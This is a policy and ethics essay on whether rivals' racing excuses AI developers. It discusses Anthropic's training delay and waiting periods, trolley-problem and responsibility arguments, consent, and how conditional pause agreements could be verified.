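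Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. This is a shorter version of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, since a model can't speed up the development of its successor until it is used for that research.

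Amodei wrote that the six-week delay was "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project, whose alternative to Amodei's plan starts with a full pause, used its model of AI progress and estimated a much smaller effect.

Lifland reports the project's results for two milestones. The first is an AI as good at AI research as the best humans, which would fully automate that research. The second is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Each figure is the median of a wide range of outcomes.

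| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, other research continues | Dangerous capabilities in general | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

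By one estimate, Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run will delay progress by only two or three days, because its researchers will keep looking for better methods and improving existing models. By January they will presumably know how to do the run better than they would have in November, which makes up for much of the lost time. A waiting period causes a longer delay because it interferes with the process that makes AI research faster, and the delays build up over successive models. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

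Amodei and Lifland seem to disagree about how much Anthropic gave up, and up to a point both can be right. Releasing the new model to customers six weeks late could be a serious commercial sacrifice even if Anthropic's research falls only days behind. But a research delay that short gives the world little extra time to prepare. If an extra year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, the rough figure used earlier, then three days lower it by about 0.04 points, four weeks by about 0.4, and five months by about 2.

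The figures for the waiting periods also depend on which companies observe them. Lifland's group assumes, generously by its own account, that the 60 to 90 day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait only as an experiment. If Anthropic alone waits while OpenAI is level with it, OpenAI still reaches each milestone on its own schedule, so the world gains almost nothing from the wait itself. Premise 5 is strongest in this case. Anthropic might still gain practice at waiting, which Lifland counts as a benefit, and set an example that others could copy or a legislature could make mandatory.

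Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest share sale on record, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though they may have risen for other reasons. A forum post, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, had imagined the company halting development under its own policy with a two-month lead. It guessed that this would cost perhaps $2 billion of the company's market value a day, which would come to about $120 billion over the two months. The real delay was far milder, so the share price can't show that the guess was wrong, but it does suggest that a company has some room to slow down before its shareholders object.

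To a sceptic, the timing looks worse, because Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after selling its shares, so the sale did not test whether buyers would have paid less for a company that was holding back. The company chose the length of the delay, and in January it will decide whether its safety work has gone well enough to begin the run. As with OpenAI, outsiders might wonder whether the run was simply late. Other promises give them some reason for suspicion. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts against compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts.

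Anthropic's defenders can answer that the company has held back when it didn't have to. Its policy didn't require this delay, and no incident prompted it. The limited release of Mythos also supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up revenue before. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous training runs, including Anthropic's, so he isn't asking for trust alone. Evaluators now work inside the company, which they didn't do when it held back the first Claude. With enough access, they could tell whether a release was deliberately delayed or simply late.

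Geoffrey Irving proposed that a company publicly halt all its capability research and resume if the others don't join in. No company has tried this. Anthropic's delay leaves most of its capability research running, and OpenAI stopped because it had to repair its own systems. Neither company said it was waiting to see what its rivals would do. So the strongest version of premise 5, that nobody would follow a leading company that stopped outright and asked others to do the same, remains untested.

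## Does it excuse a developer that someone else would have built it?

Even if rivals would carry on after one company stopped, and the same harm would happen anyway, it's a further question whether that company may be the one to cause it. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, using thought experiments about runaway trams, weapons laboratories and stolen beans.

### The driver and the bystander

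Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared the driver of a runaway tram with a judge. Rioters are holding five hostages and will kill them unless the judge punishes someone for a crime. The judge can't find the culprit, but could frame an innocent man and have him executed. The driver and the judge can each save five people by killing one. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one person, yet are appalled by the idea of framing the innocent man.

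Foot explains this by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge injures nobody by refusing. If he agreed, he would injure one man to help others, and in general we have a stricter duty not to injure people than to help them. For instance, we may not murder someone to get food for our starving children.

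She also points out that if only the number of victims mattered, a tyrant could make it our duty to torture one man by threatening to torture five, and a murderer who always kept his word could make it our duty to kill. The inevitability argument has a similar problem if only consequences count, because a developer's duty to build then grows stronger as its rivals become more reckless. Tan's "saviour premium" roughly quantifies this effect.

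Judith Jarvis Thomson began writing about Foot's problem in 1976. In her version in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing near the switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he fails to save the five but doesn't kill them. Foot's distinction therefore seems to forbid him to turn the trolley, since that would kill one person to save five. Thomson thought he was permitted to turn it.

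Thomson's reason was what she called a "distributive exemption". If something will do harm whatever we do, we may make it harm fewer people, as long as we don't violate anyone's rights to do it, as we would by shoving a man off a bridge to block the trolley. But the exemption covers only threats that already exist. In a case she takes from Foot, doctors could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they can't move. They may not make the gas. If lethal fumes were already drifting towards the five from the building next door, though, the doctors would be allowed to divert the fumes towards the one.

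In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. She gave him a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. If he can do that, "how dare he" turn it onto the workman, she asks, in a passage quoted in Di Nucci's *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*. She reasons that someone who wouldn't make a sacrifice for a good deed himself isn't entitled to force that sacrifice on another person. She concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley even when he can't sacrifice himself. As Kamm (2024) discusses, this brings back the distinction between killing and letting die. The driver may turn the trolley because he will kill somebody either way, but the bystander has to let the five die. Graham argues in *Thomson's Trolley Problem* (2017) that her new view is mistaken.

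Di Nucci tested Thomson's idea on 152 people in 2011. Of those who saw the ordinary bystander case first, 67 percent said they should flip the switch, compared with 39 percent of those who had first considered sacrificing themselves. In a third group, who first saw a three-way choice without self-sacrifice, the figure was 56 percent. Di Nucci takes this as support for Thomson, though the groups were small and the results might only show that people's intuitions about these cases are easy to change. Either way, the claim that most people would flip the switch is weak support for building AGI.

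### Which of them is the developer?

A company already at the frontier is a bit like Foot's driver, because its own machine is moving. But Foot's driver may steer towards the one workman only because his brakes have failed, and a developer can still brake. OpenAI halted some of its training in August and September 2026, and Anthropic has postponed a training run. So if a developer is like the driver, it should slow down or stop.

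The bystander is a better match for people who haven't joined the race, since they threaten nobody so far and the trolley is someone else's. On Thomson's 1985 view, a bystander may divert the trolley, and people outside the race can do something similar by campaigning for regulation or helping a careless company fix its safeguards. Founding a new company is different, because it adds a second trolley without diverting the first.

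A careful developer that enters the race looks most like someone who builds a second trolley with better brakes and sends it down the line, hoping it arrives first. This is very close to making the gas in Foot's example, because it creates a new danger to prevent an existing one. Foot's principle and both of Thomson's views seem to rule that out.

The sixth patient, however, was safe until the doctors made the gas, whereas everyone is already at risk from a careless developer's AI. That makes the careful developer more like a surgeon who operates on a dying patient. The operation adds a new danger, but to someone the disease already threatens. We let surgeons do this largely because the patient consents, so the developer's justification also depends heavily on consent.

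Thomson describes another surgeon, whose five patients are dying because he carelessly gave them the wrong drug. If they die, he will have killed them, but he still may not cut up a healthy visitor for organs to save them. The AI companies are in a similar position, since some of the people who now say they must race helped to start the race, as the history of GPT-3 shows. They have a stronger duty to repair the damage than a newcomer would have, but that duty doesn't permit them to endanger other people while repairing it.

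It is unclear whether the developers would pass Thomson's 2008 test. They face the danger along with everyone else, so they aren't imposing a risk that they refuse to share. But they stand to gain far more than most of the people they put at risk, and they could instead make the sacrifice by giving up their place in the race. OpenAI's charter promised something like this, that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-minded project and help it if the project came close to AGI first. Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams, describes the clause as mostly unrealistic in *Principles for the AGI Race*.

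### George's job

The philosopher Bernard Williams devised a case that is closer to the inevitability argument than any trolley problem. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go to another chemist without scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

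A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they do overall, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams doubts that this could be right at all. He traces the utilitarian's answer to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent, including what other people do, as for what I do myself. Williams thinks this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what he is trying to do with his life. If he has to drop it whenever another chemist's enthusiasm changes which choice does the most good, other people's projects determine how he lives. Williams thinks a utilitarian can't even make sense of the integrity George would lose.

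Williams doesn't say that integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but will let the other nineteen go if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams allows that Jim perhaps should, but objects to treating the answer as obvious.

A consequentialist (someone who thinks that only consequences make actions right or wrong) can reply that George's distress counts, but for little compared with the lives of the people a more zealous chemist's weapons might kill. Those people wouldn't care whether George had taken part. A consequentialist can also argue for refusing by citing indirect effects, such as the example George would set. Williams is suspicious of this move, because people tend to believe in such effects when they need them to reach a respectable conclusion. The same suspicion applies to both sides of the AI debate, since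 it is convenient for a critic to believe that a company's refusal would have a large effect, and for the company to believe that its presence makes everyone safer.

Even if the consequentialist is right about George, I don't think it follows that a careful developer should join the race. First, George keeps the zealous chemist out of the job by taking it, whereas OpenAI carried on after Anthropic's founders left, and the field gained another company. Second, George can do good by working slowly, but a developer that works slowly won't stay at the frontier. George's case is a better argument for a careful person taking a job at an existing company when a careless person would otherwise fill it, and only if the job gives them some chance to slow down the dangerous work.

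### When nobody seems to make a difference

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is hard to answer for anyone who judges actions only by their consequences, as Glover (1975) admits in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover largely judges actions that way himself, and accepts that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people claim to make no difference far more often than is justified.

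In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). The villagers are as hungry as they were the first time. Glover concludes that when many tiny contributions add up to a harm, we should hold each contributor responsible for a fraction of it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, explains this "principle of divisibility" alongside what Glover calls size illusions, in which we wrongly move from "I can't end the famine" to "I can't help anyone".

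The principle matters for people who make small contributions to the AI race. Suppose a hundred investors, chip suppliers and researchers together bring advanced AI forward by a year, and losing a year of preparation adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the rough figure used earlier. If they contribute equally, each moves the date by less than four days but adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, and 0.05 percent of eight billion people is four million expected deaths.

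It helps less with George, whose refusal wouldn't reduce the research at all. In cases like his, Glover looks for side effects, including what he calls spirals. A party that loses a few votes looks like a loser and then loses more, so a vote can matter even when it doesn't change the result. The AI race may have grown similarly, as each new company made the race look more certain to the next. Kagan (2011) adds another consequentialist answer, that someone who will probably make no difference may still have a small chance of making a very large one. This applies to a researcher who might, without knowing it, be the next Alec Radford.

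In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses cases in which the excuse is true. In one, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we only ask what difference each one made, neither of them harmed him, which can't be right. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

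Parfit defines the group that did a harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. If it didn't have to be the smallest, we could add any innocent person to it. Suppose three developers are each about to build dangerous AI, and any one of them would build it if the other two stopped. Each can be right that the world would be no safer if it alone stopped. The three are still responsible together, and as a group they can't truthfully say that it would have happened anyway, since it wouldn't have happened if all three had stopped.

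Parfit describes a case where the excuse works. Someone has poisoned a man, who will soon die in pain. A second person can save somebody else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person should do it. Without the poison, the second person would never have killed the man, so the poisoner alone is to blame for his death.

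A developer that builds AI only because its rivals are building it would like to place the responsibility on them. Hassabis and Amodei came close to claiming this excuse in January 2026, when they said they would favour a pause if everyone joined. But their rivals can claim it too. If every developer is building only because the others are, no single developer started the race, and the responsibility falls back on the group. Each developer then probably has a duty to do its share of the work of getting the group to stop. Amodei's proposals for pacing are the right sort of contribution. A company that campaigns against rules that would bind all of its rivals is failing in this duty, even if it is right that stopping alone would be pointless.

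### Would you murder Bob?

The two participants in the forum debate about Anthropic that supplied the 15 and 30 percent figures also argued about this excuse. One, a critic of the company, said that racing to build something that might kill everyone is wrong in the way that murder is wrong, whatever the local benefits. The other saw a crucial difference, because someone you don't murder lives, but if you don't race to AGI, someone else may build it and everybody may die anyway.

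The critic replied that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not murder him, even by a method slightly less likely to succeed. The defender thought the word "murder" was misleading, since Anthropic doesn't intend to kill anyone, and preferred the example of a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critic answered that surgeons may not perform such operations on people who haven't consented.

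I think the defender is right that Anthropic isn't planning a murder, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They didn't want anybody to die, but she says we would still consider them murderers. A careful developer differs from the merchants in that it is unsure whether its product is deadly and believes that people will otherwise get something worse.

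The critic agreed that consequences are what matter in the end, but argued that people predict them badly, especially when they stand to gain, and so do better if they make no exceptions to rules like "don't build a doomsday machine". The defender replied that nobody developed such rules with this situation in mind, and that what matters is lowering the chance of extinction.

The rule has an advantage here, because nobody has reliable values for most of the numbers in the earlier formula, and the people estimating them have a lot of money at stake. But today's models aren't doomsday machines, and the rule doesn't identify the first model that will be. A developer who follows it still has to estimate the risk from its own models, though not from everyone else's.

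Another critic put the objection more personally. Someone who was killing this critic and their friends might believe that a different killer would be worse, but the critic would still ask them to stop. It is reasonable to ask the same of a developer, even one who is right that another developer would be worse. Each person has a claim against each developer not to be put in danger, and they don't lose their claim against one because another ignores it. Thomson made a similar point about the trolley problem in 1985. She thought that the bystander may turn the trolley, but that he wrongs the workman by doing so, because the workman never volunteered. A developer could likewise be justified in building AI and still wrong the people it endangers, in which case it owes them an explanation and some say in what it does next.

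An Anthropic employee wrote in a related thread that they work on making the company's models more capable because they think it reduces the risk of extinction overall. They put the chance that this work is a horrible mistake and "immensely harmful for the world" at around 25 percent. If the good done in the other 75 percent of cases is as large as the harm, the expected benefit is three times the expected harm. Saunders thinks people who impose serious risks on others need a much bigger margin than that, because their estimates could easily be wrong. He thinks a ratio of 1.1 wouldn't be enough, but perhaps 10 would. To reach 10, the good would have to be more than three times as large as the harm.

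The employee argued that taking a job at an AI company usually isn't a serious moral violation, because most staff don't believe their work does the harm critics say it does. The critic of racing disagreed, saying that people who work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam bear some responsibility for cleaning up, even if they didn't know. The employee then conceded that many people at AI companies may be guilty of something like negligence. Someone who admits to a 25 percent chance of disaster is much more honest than someone who doesn't think about it, but couldn't plead ignorance later.

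### Nobody asked the passengers

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but would carry a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and the two relatives in the back seat. The driver at least asks them first. Häggström points out that Altman has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives his products may put at risk.

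Medicine's rule of informed consent would be hard to apply here. If everyone on Earth had a veto, nobody could build anything that affects many people, but without that veto, some people will face risks they never agreed to. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025 he wrote that no such election had taken place. President Trump won an election and rejects a slowdown, which counts somewhat toward consent. But only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, and he tells Americans that the danger isn't real.

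A developer could argue that people would consent if asked. In the earlier worked example, a careful developer lowers the risk from 30 percent to 26.25 percent by joining. Given only those two options, nearly everybody would choose the lower risk. This is the best moral defence of building I know of, and it doesn't depend on treating anyone as a sacrifice.

But people would surely want to know the other options, and in that example a halt lowers the risk to 5 percent. Williams warned that philosophers' examples tend to leave out alternatives arbitrarily and to omit how the person got into the situation. Jim's case is different because the villagers against the wall understand what is going on and are begging him to accept, while the public hasn't begged anybody to build AGI first.

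Asking once wouldn't be enough either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept for AI's benefits their "Faust parameter", and has put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. The forum post *The Social Impact of Trolley Problems* makes a similar point with a bystander who finds the same five people on the track every day and saves them by killing somebody else, a choice that looks sensible each time but eventually leaves hardly anyone alive.

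The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced a smaller version of this choice. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report ended by calling for further work. The test went ahead in July 1945. Häggström sees it as a precedent for releasing AI models whose risks nobody fully understands. Saunders is more forgiving because he thinks the calculations showed beyond reasonable doubt that the atmosphere would not ignite. He would have opposed the test if the evidence had been much weaker, and he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high.

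Saunders wants anyone who faces a decision like this to seek the broadest legitimate authority possible. At the very least, people with vast money or power at stake shouldn't decide alone. The Manhattan Project largely hid its work from Congress. Amodei has done better by asking for a law that would bind Anthropic too. Until there is such a law, though, the company decides for itself which risks to impose on everyone else.

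### Leaving when the reason is gone

The Manhattan Project also had an inevitability argument. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. One of them, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat, resigned at the end of 1944, once it was clear that Germany wouldn't build a bomb. Hardly any of his colleagues followed him, and the work continued after Germany surrendered the following May.

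Saunders, who later resigned from OpenAI, hopes that he would have done what Rotblat did. He concludes from Rotblat's example that anyone who justifies dangerous work by pointing to a rival should write down in advance when they would stop, for instance if their lead became long enough or the rival became less dangerous. They should also keep checking how close the rival really is, and seriously try to negotiate, because that takes few resources compared with racing. Saunders thinks a company could stop making its models more capable and work on making them reliable, without sending everybody home. He says he saw hardly any serious effort to do these things while he was at OpenAI.

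An AI company will find it harder to know when to leave than Rotblat did. He only needed to know whether Germany was still trying to build a bomb. A developer that justifies itself by its rivals' carelessness has to keep asking whether they are still more careless than it is, and whether they would stop if it did. Its own staff are best placed to answer, but they also have the most to lose if the answer is that they should leave. Someone who stays can always find another rival, as the Americans did when the Soviet Union replaced Germany.

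Rotblat's departure made no noticeable difference to the bomb. Other physicists did his work, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan eight months later. The claim that someone else would do it anyway was at least as true of him as it has been of anyone at an AI company. He left because his reason for doing the work himself was gone.

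## Is it fair to dismiss restraint as harmful idealism?

A defender of the inevitability argument could criticize Rotblat for resigning, because he kept his own conscience clear while the project lost one of the few people who cared enough to leave. The equivalent complaint in AI is that a careful developer who refuses to build keeps a clear conscience but leaves the work to someone worse, and everyone else suffers the consequences.

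### The case against clean hands

Amodei complained in September that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*. Later that month Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, published "You can't do safety from second place". Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* lists the piece among the references for a podcast episode. Its title makes a stronger claim than Amodei did, since he conceded two months later that a company in second place can still do some good.

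Scott Alexander has made the most developed version of the argument that restraint does harm. According to Grace's 2022 summary of an earlier post of his, he argued that people worried about AI who try to slow it down mostly slow down the United States, and someone elsewhere takes the lead. He also argued that criticising AI companies mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful ones, so the reckless ones build it first. Moral pressure works best on people who already care, so they are the first to leave.

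His 2026 essay against SURA, the policy of stopping alone and raising awareness, adds that trying to bring about a global pause this way can make survival less likely if the pause doesn't happen. Suppose the chance of a pause that everyone joins is 10 percent. Humanity's chance of survival is 95 percent if the pause happens, and 75 percent if it doesn't and careful companies lead the race. The overall chance of survival is then 77 percent. If the careful people leave and the 75 drops to 70, their departure has to raise the chance of a pause from 10 to 28 percent to keep the overall chance at 77. Anyone who leaves without asking whether such an increase is plausible is taking a serious risk with other people's lives.

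But the result depends heavily on how much damage the walkout does. If it lowers the 75 only to 74, a 14 percent chance of a pause is enough. Mowshowitz disputes the estimate of the damage more than the logic. He agrees that all the careful people leaving at once would ruin the fallback, but thinks a moderate amount of quitting and protest could improve even it.

It seems fair to call SURA idealism, since it would have careful companies stop without considering what would happen next. But Mowshowitz says that hardly anyone holds the full version. Most people who want restraint want those companies' rivals to stop too.

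### Stopping alone and stopping together

It is easy to confuse "stopping alone is futile" with "stopping is futile". Alexander himself made fun of this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in March 2026. A supporter of a pause proposes a deal between America and China that both sides could enforce, and the opponent answers, "We can't unilaterally pause AI!" The supporter suggests that each country monitor the other's data centres, that they agree in advance on what would start and end the pause, and that people keep using existing chatbots in the meantime, but the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause.

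Some of the actual debate is more careful than a dismissal of restraint as idealism. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that one lab pausing alone would only change who leads, and it asked for a joint arrangement instead. Amodei was less careful in November, when he rejected a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz takes him to mean a pause by America, or by Anthropic, that China doesn't join. If so, that reason doesn't count against a pause that China joins.

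A defender can reply that nobody is offering a joint pause, so anyone who refuses to build today refuses alone. That is a good reason for a company not to act as if a deal existed, but it isn't a reason to oppose working for one or to call the people who want one naive about rivals.

Others oppose even a pause that everyone joins. In *This Time Is Always Different*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that regions that blocked big changes have on average done badly. He says committees that hold back a change until it looks safe usually just keep blocking it, and he knows of none that later let the change through. He is alarmed by the powers a global pause would require, and expects researchers to learn little about AI during one.

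Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that people would stop AI and then fail to restart it for a very long time. She compares this worry to refusing help when you're on fire in case you never get warm again. Hanson's argument has some historical support, since American nuclear power has barely grown since 1990. But he also thinks AI is unlikely to kill us. Someone who shares Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe can't rely on Hanson's argument without explaining why a long delay would be nearly as bad.

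### Which plan is too ambitious?

Grace's 2022 essay opens with a conversation she had kept hearing. Some people fear that AI will kill everyone, so they propose to prevent this by designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness. When others say this sounds ambitious, the first group replies that it is important and that they are extremely smart. A decade and a half later, they give up. When someone then suggests stopping the dangerous AI from being built, they object that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and say that they aren't delusional.

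She doesn't say that slowing AI down is easy. She objects that people are eager to tackle huge technical obstacles but resigned to huge political ones, although it is far from obvious which are bigger.

A decent reply is that a small team can work on alignment without anyone's permission, whereas a slowdown needs the consent of people who don't believe in the danger. But a team that has to be first also depends on other people, because its rivals must stay behind and its own bosses must stop in time. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at about 25 percent, but thinks a really good version of his fallback plan would work more than 90 percent of the time. He evidently doesn't expect that version, so his plan, like restraint, has an ideal form that people may fail to live up to.

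Grace also thinks people picture slowing down as either sabotage or an impossibly perfect treaty, when researchers can choose other work, funders can stop paying, and labs can publish less. In the 1940s Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged for journals to hold back nuclear results that might have helped Germany, while recording who had made each discovery first. People also coordinate without any agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, because nobody wants to, and almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would be weird, even though many people find them more attractive than modern ones. Restraint is much harder with AI, since its builders expect to gain a great deal, but the clothing example shows that a norm can hold even when people would individually like to break it.

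### What a refusal can do

Dismissing a refusal as an empty gesture assumes that nobody reacts to it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a counterexample, even if other causes were already pushing company heads towards a slowdown. David Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* makes the sceptical point in its title.

Coxon's example is awkward for both sides. People listened partly because he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave him standing that someone who had refused to join wouldn't have had. But the hundredth researcher to resign would get much less attention than he did.

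Employees who stay also have some influence, which they would lose by resigning together. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that by the evening of 28 July, 546 of Anthropic's roughly 5,567 employees, or 9.8 percent, had signed a petition asking for the means to slow AI development. If they all resigned in protest, politicians would certainly notice, but Anthropic would lose the most openly worried tenth of its staff. The petition impressed people largely because its signers still worked there.

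The effect of leaving probably depends on who leaves. A well-known researcher with something new to tell the public may do more good by quitting, as SURA asks. But SURA also asks the person who runs the system that monitors dangerous agents to quit, and that person may do more good by staying.

### Who gains from the conclusion

The conclusion "we are the good guys, so we should go faster" is convenient for whoever reaches it. Vitalik Buterin compares Alexander's plan with a jingoistic post by an American tech entrepreneur and finds that they recommend the same thing in different tones. He then applies a distinction Alexander drew in the 2010s between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks racing is the second kind, because a reckless company that believes in itself can make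 the same argument and move just as fast.

Pace quotes Alexander's reply that he does favour bargaining and has always put a mutual pause first. This answers the charge that he wants a race, but it leaves open who decides that the bargaining has failed. A company that is ahead may reach that conclusion early.

The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* blames status as well as money. It suggests that some people want to be first for the prestige, persuade themselves that they would be the safest developers, and pass this belief on to colleagues who sincerely want to help.

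Critics accuse Anthropic of profiting from calls to slow down as well as from the argument for racing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for a share sale, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, only days before its June call for a way to slow down. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, supports outside evaluation but wrote that "protecting a company's commercial advantage is not a 'safety goal'", according to The Indian Express. Both accusations could be true, since a company could gain a lead by racing and then keep it through a slowdown on favorable terms.

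None of this makes the company wrong. Anyone can examine whether Chinese developers would keep developing AI if Anthropic stopped, whatever Anthropic stands to gain. But outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that it is safer than its rivals, or that it would stop if they did, so its financial interest is a good reason to discount those claims.

### Would they want a pause if everyone joined?

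Alexander asks whether AI leaders would want a pause that included everyone who matters. Their answers would test that last claim, and Mowshowitz wants Amodei to give his.

A protest group called StopTheRace.ai had already made a similar demand. It planned to gather outside the companies' offices on 21 March and ask each to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do so. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* explains that the group left out Google DeepMind because Demis Hassabis had informally agreed in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new safety policy did not commit to it. Alexander thought the request was reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mainly raise awareness.

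The answers so far are mostly sympathetic but vague. Hassabis's "I think so" in January is the clearest yes, but he added that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, which is far short of a pause. Liron Shapira, who transcribes the exchange in the podcast episode *Special Report*, doubts that Hassabis speaks for the whole company. When an OpenAI employee wrote that he would probably press a magic button for a coordinated slowdown, a DeepMind policy lead replied with a cartoon of someone aiming a rifle at a person in a Pause AI hat.

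Amodei agreed with Hassabis in January, but his November essay doesn't address the case where everyone joins, and Mowshowitz presumes Amodei would still oppose a full pause. Zuckerberg comes closest to saying no, because he thinks each company should set its own pace.

A company risks little by agreeing to stop if everyone else does, as long as that is unlikely to happen. It would commit itself to much more by writing down who counts as everyone, what they would stop doing, and who would check.

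### "We'll stop if you stop"

A conditional promise can change a rival's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, a company scores 90 if both pace, 95 if it races while the other paces, and 60 if both race. Suppose A promises to pace for as long as B does, and B believes it. B can no longer get 95 for long, because A will start racing too. B is then choosing between 90 and 60, so it paces. A also scores 90 instead of 60, without ever having to pace alone.

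Whether B gains from cheating depends on how quickly A notices. If the scores are monthly and the deal lasts a year, B gets 95 for each month before A finds out and 60 for each month after, compared with 90 every month for keeping the deal. B therefore gains only if the cheating stays hidden for more than ten months. But this assumes that A can catch up as soon as it notices. If a few secret months could give B a lasting lead, A would need to find out much sooner.

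B also has to believe A's promise. Once B is pacing, A would score 95 by breaking its word, so the promise gives B little assurance unless A would be penalized for breaking it. A could deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke the promise, or let outside evaluators announce a breach.

The promise can also fail because of timing. If two companies each say "I'll stop once you have stopped", both can keep their word and race forever. The usual solution is to list who must sign and set a date for them all to stop once everyone has signed. But everyone on the list then has a veto, which is a problem when the list is long. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 particular countries ratify it, and several, including the United States, never have. StopTheRace.ai's condition covers every AI company in the world, so a single start-up could block the deal.

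Irving also points out that a conditional pause may not be easier to get from a company than an unconditional one, though people tend to assume it is because it asks for less. The company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies don't usually do. A company that simply halts its own research can define the halt to suit its own teams, and in Irving's version the halt ends if no other company follows.

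Someone has to check any promise of restraint, and for large training runs that mostly means checking chips. A comment on the forum post *misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* argues that a pause at the frontier would bind only a few organisations with very large numbers of chips. The comment's guess is that inspectors could track about 100 times as many chips as would always escape them. If so, all the hidden chips combined would need more than eight years for a training run that the tracked chips could finish in a month, though better algorithms would shorten that.

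If people keep using existing chatbots during a pause, as Alexander's supporter proposes, inspectors also have to see what the chips are doing. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published a measure that might help with pacing, the "perplexity" of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a steep fall would suggest fast progress. The companies could in principle agree to limit how fast it falls. But base models have not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so their perplexity leaves out the many recent gains that came from it, and for now OpenAI does the measuring itself.

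Tham (2026), in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, doubts that anyone could check whether developers were complying with a pause. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles and allowed inspectors on each other's sites, but the treaty collapsed in 2019 after years of cheating accusations. Tham adds that AI training is easier to hide than missile production. That may be true of small training runs, but much less so of the largest. The treaty also lasted about three decades, far longer than the slowdown most advocates want.

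### A joint slowdown in late 2026

On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Its reason was that AI might soon build its own successors. According to The Irish Times (2026), Anthropic's AI was already writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase. Anthropic asked for a verifiable way to pause together if necessary, though some coverage described its statement as a call for a global pause.

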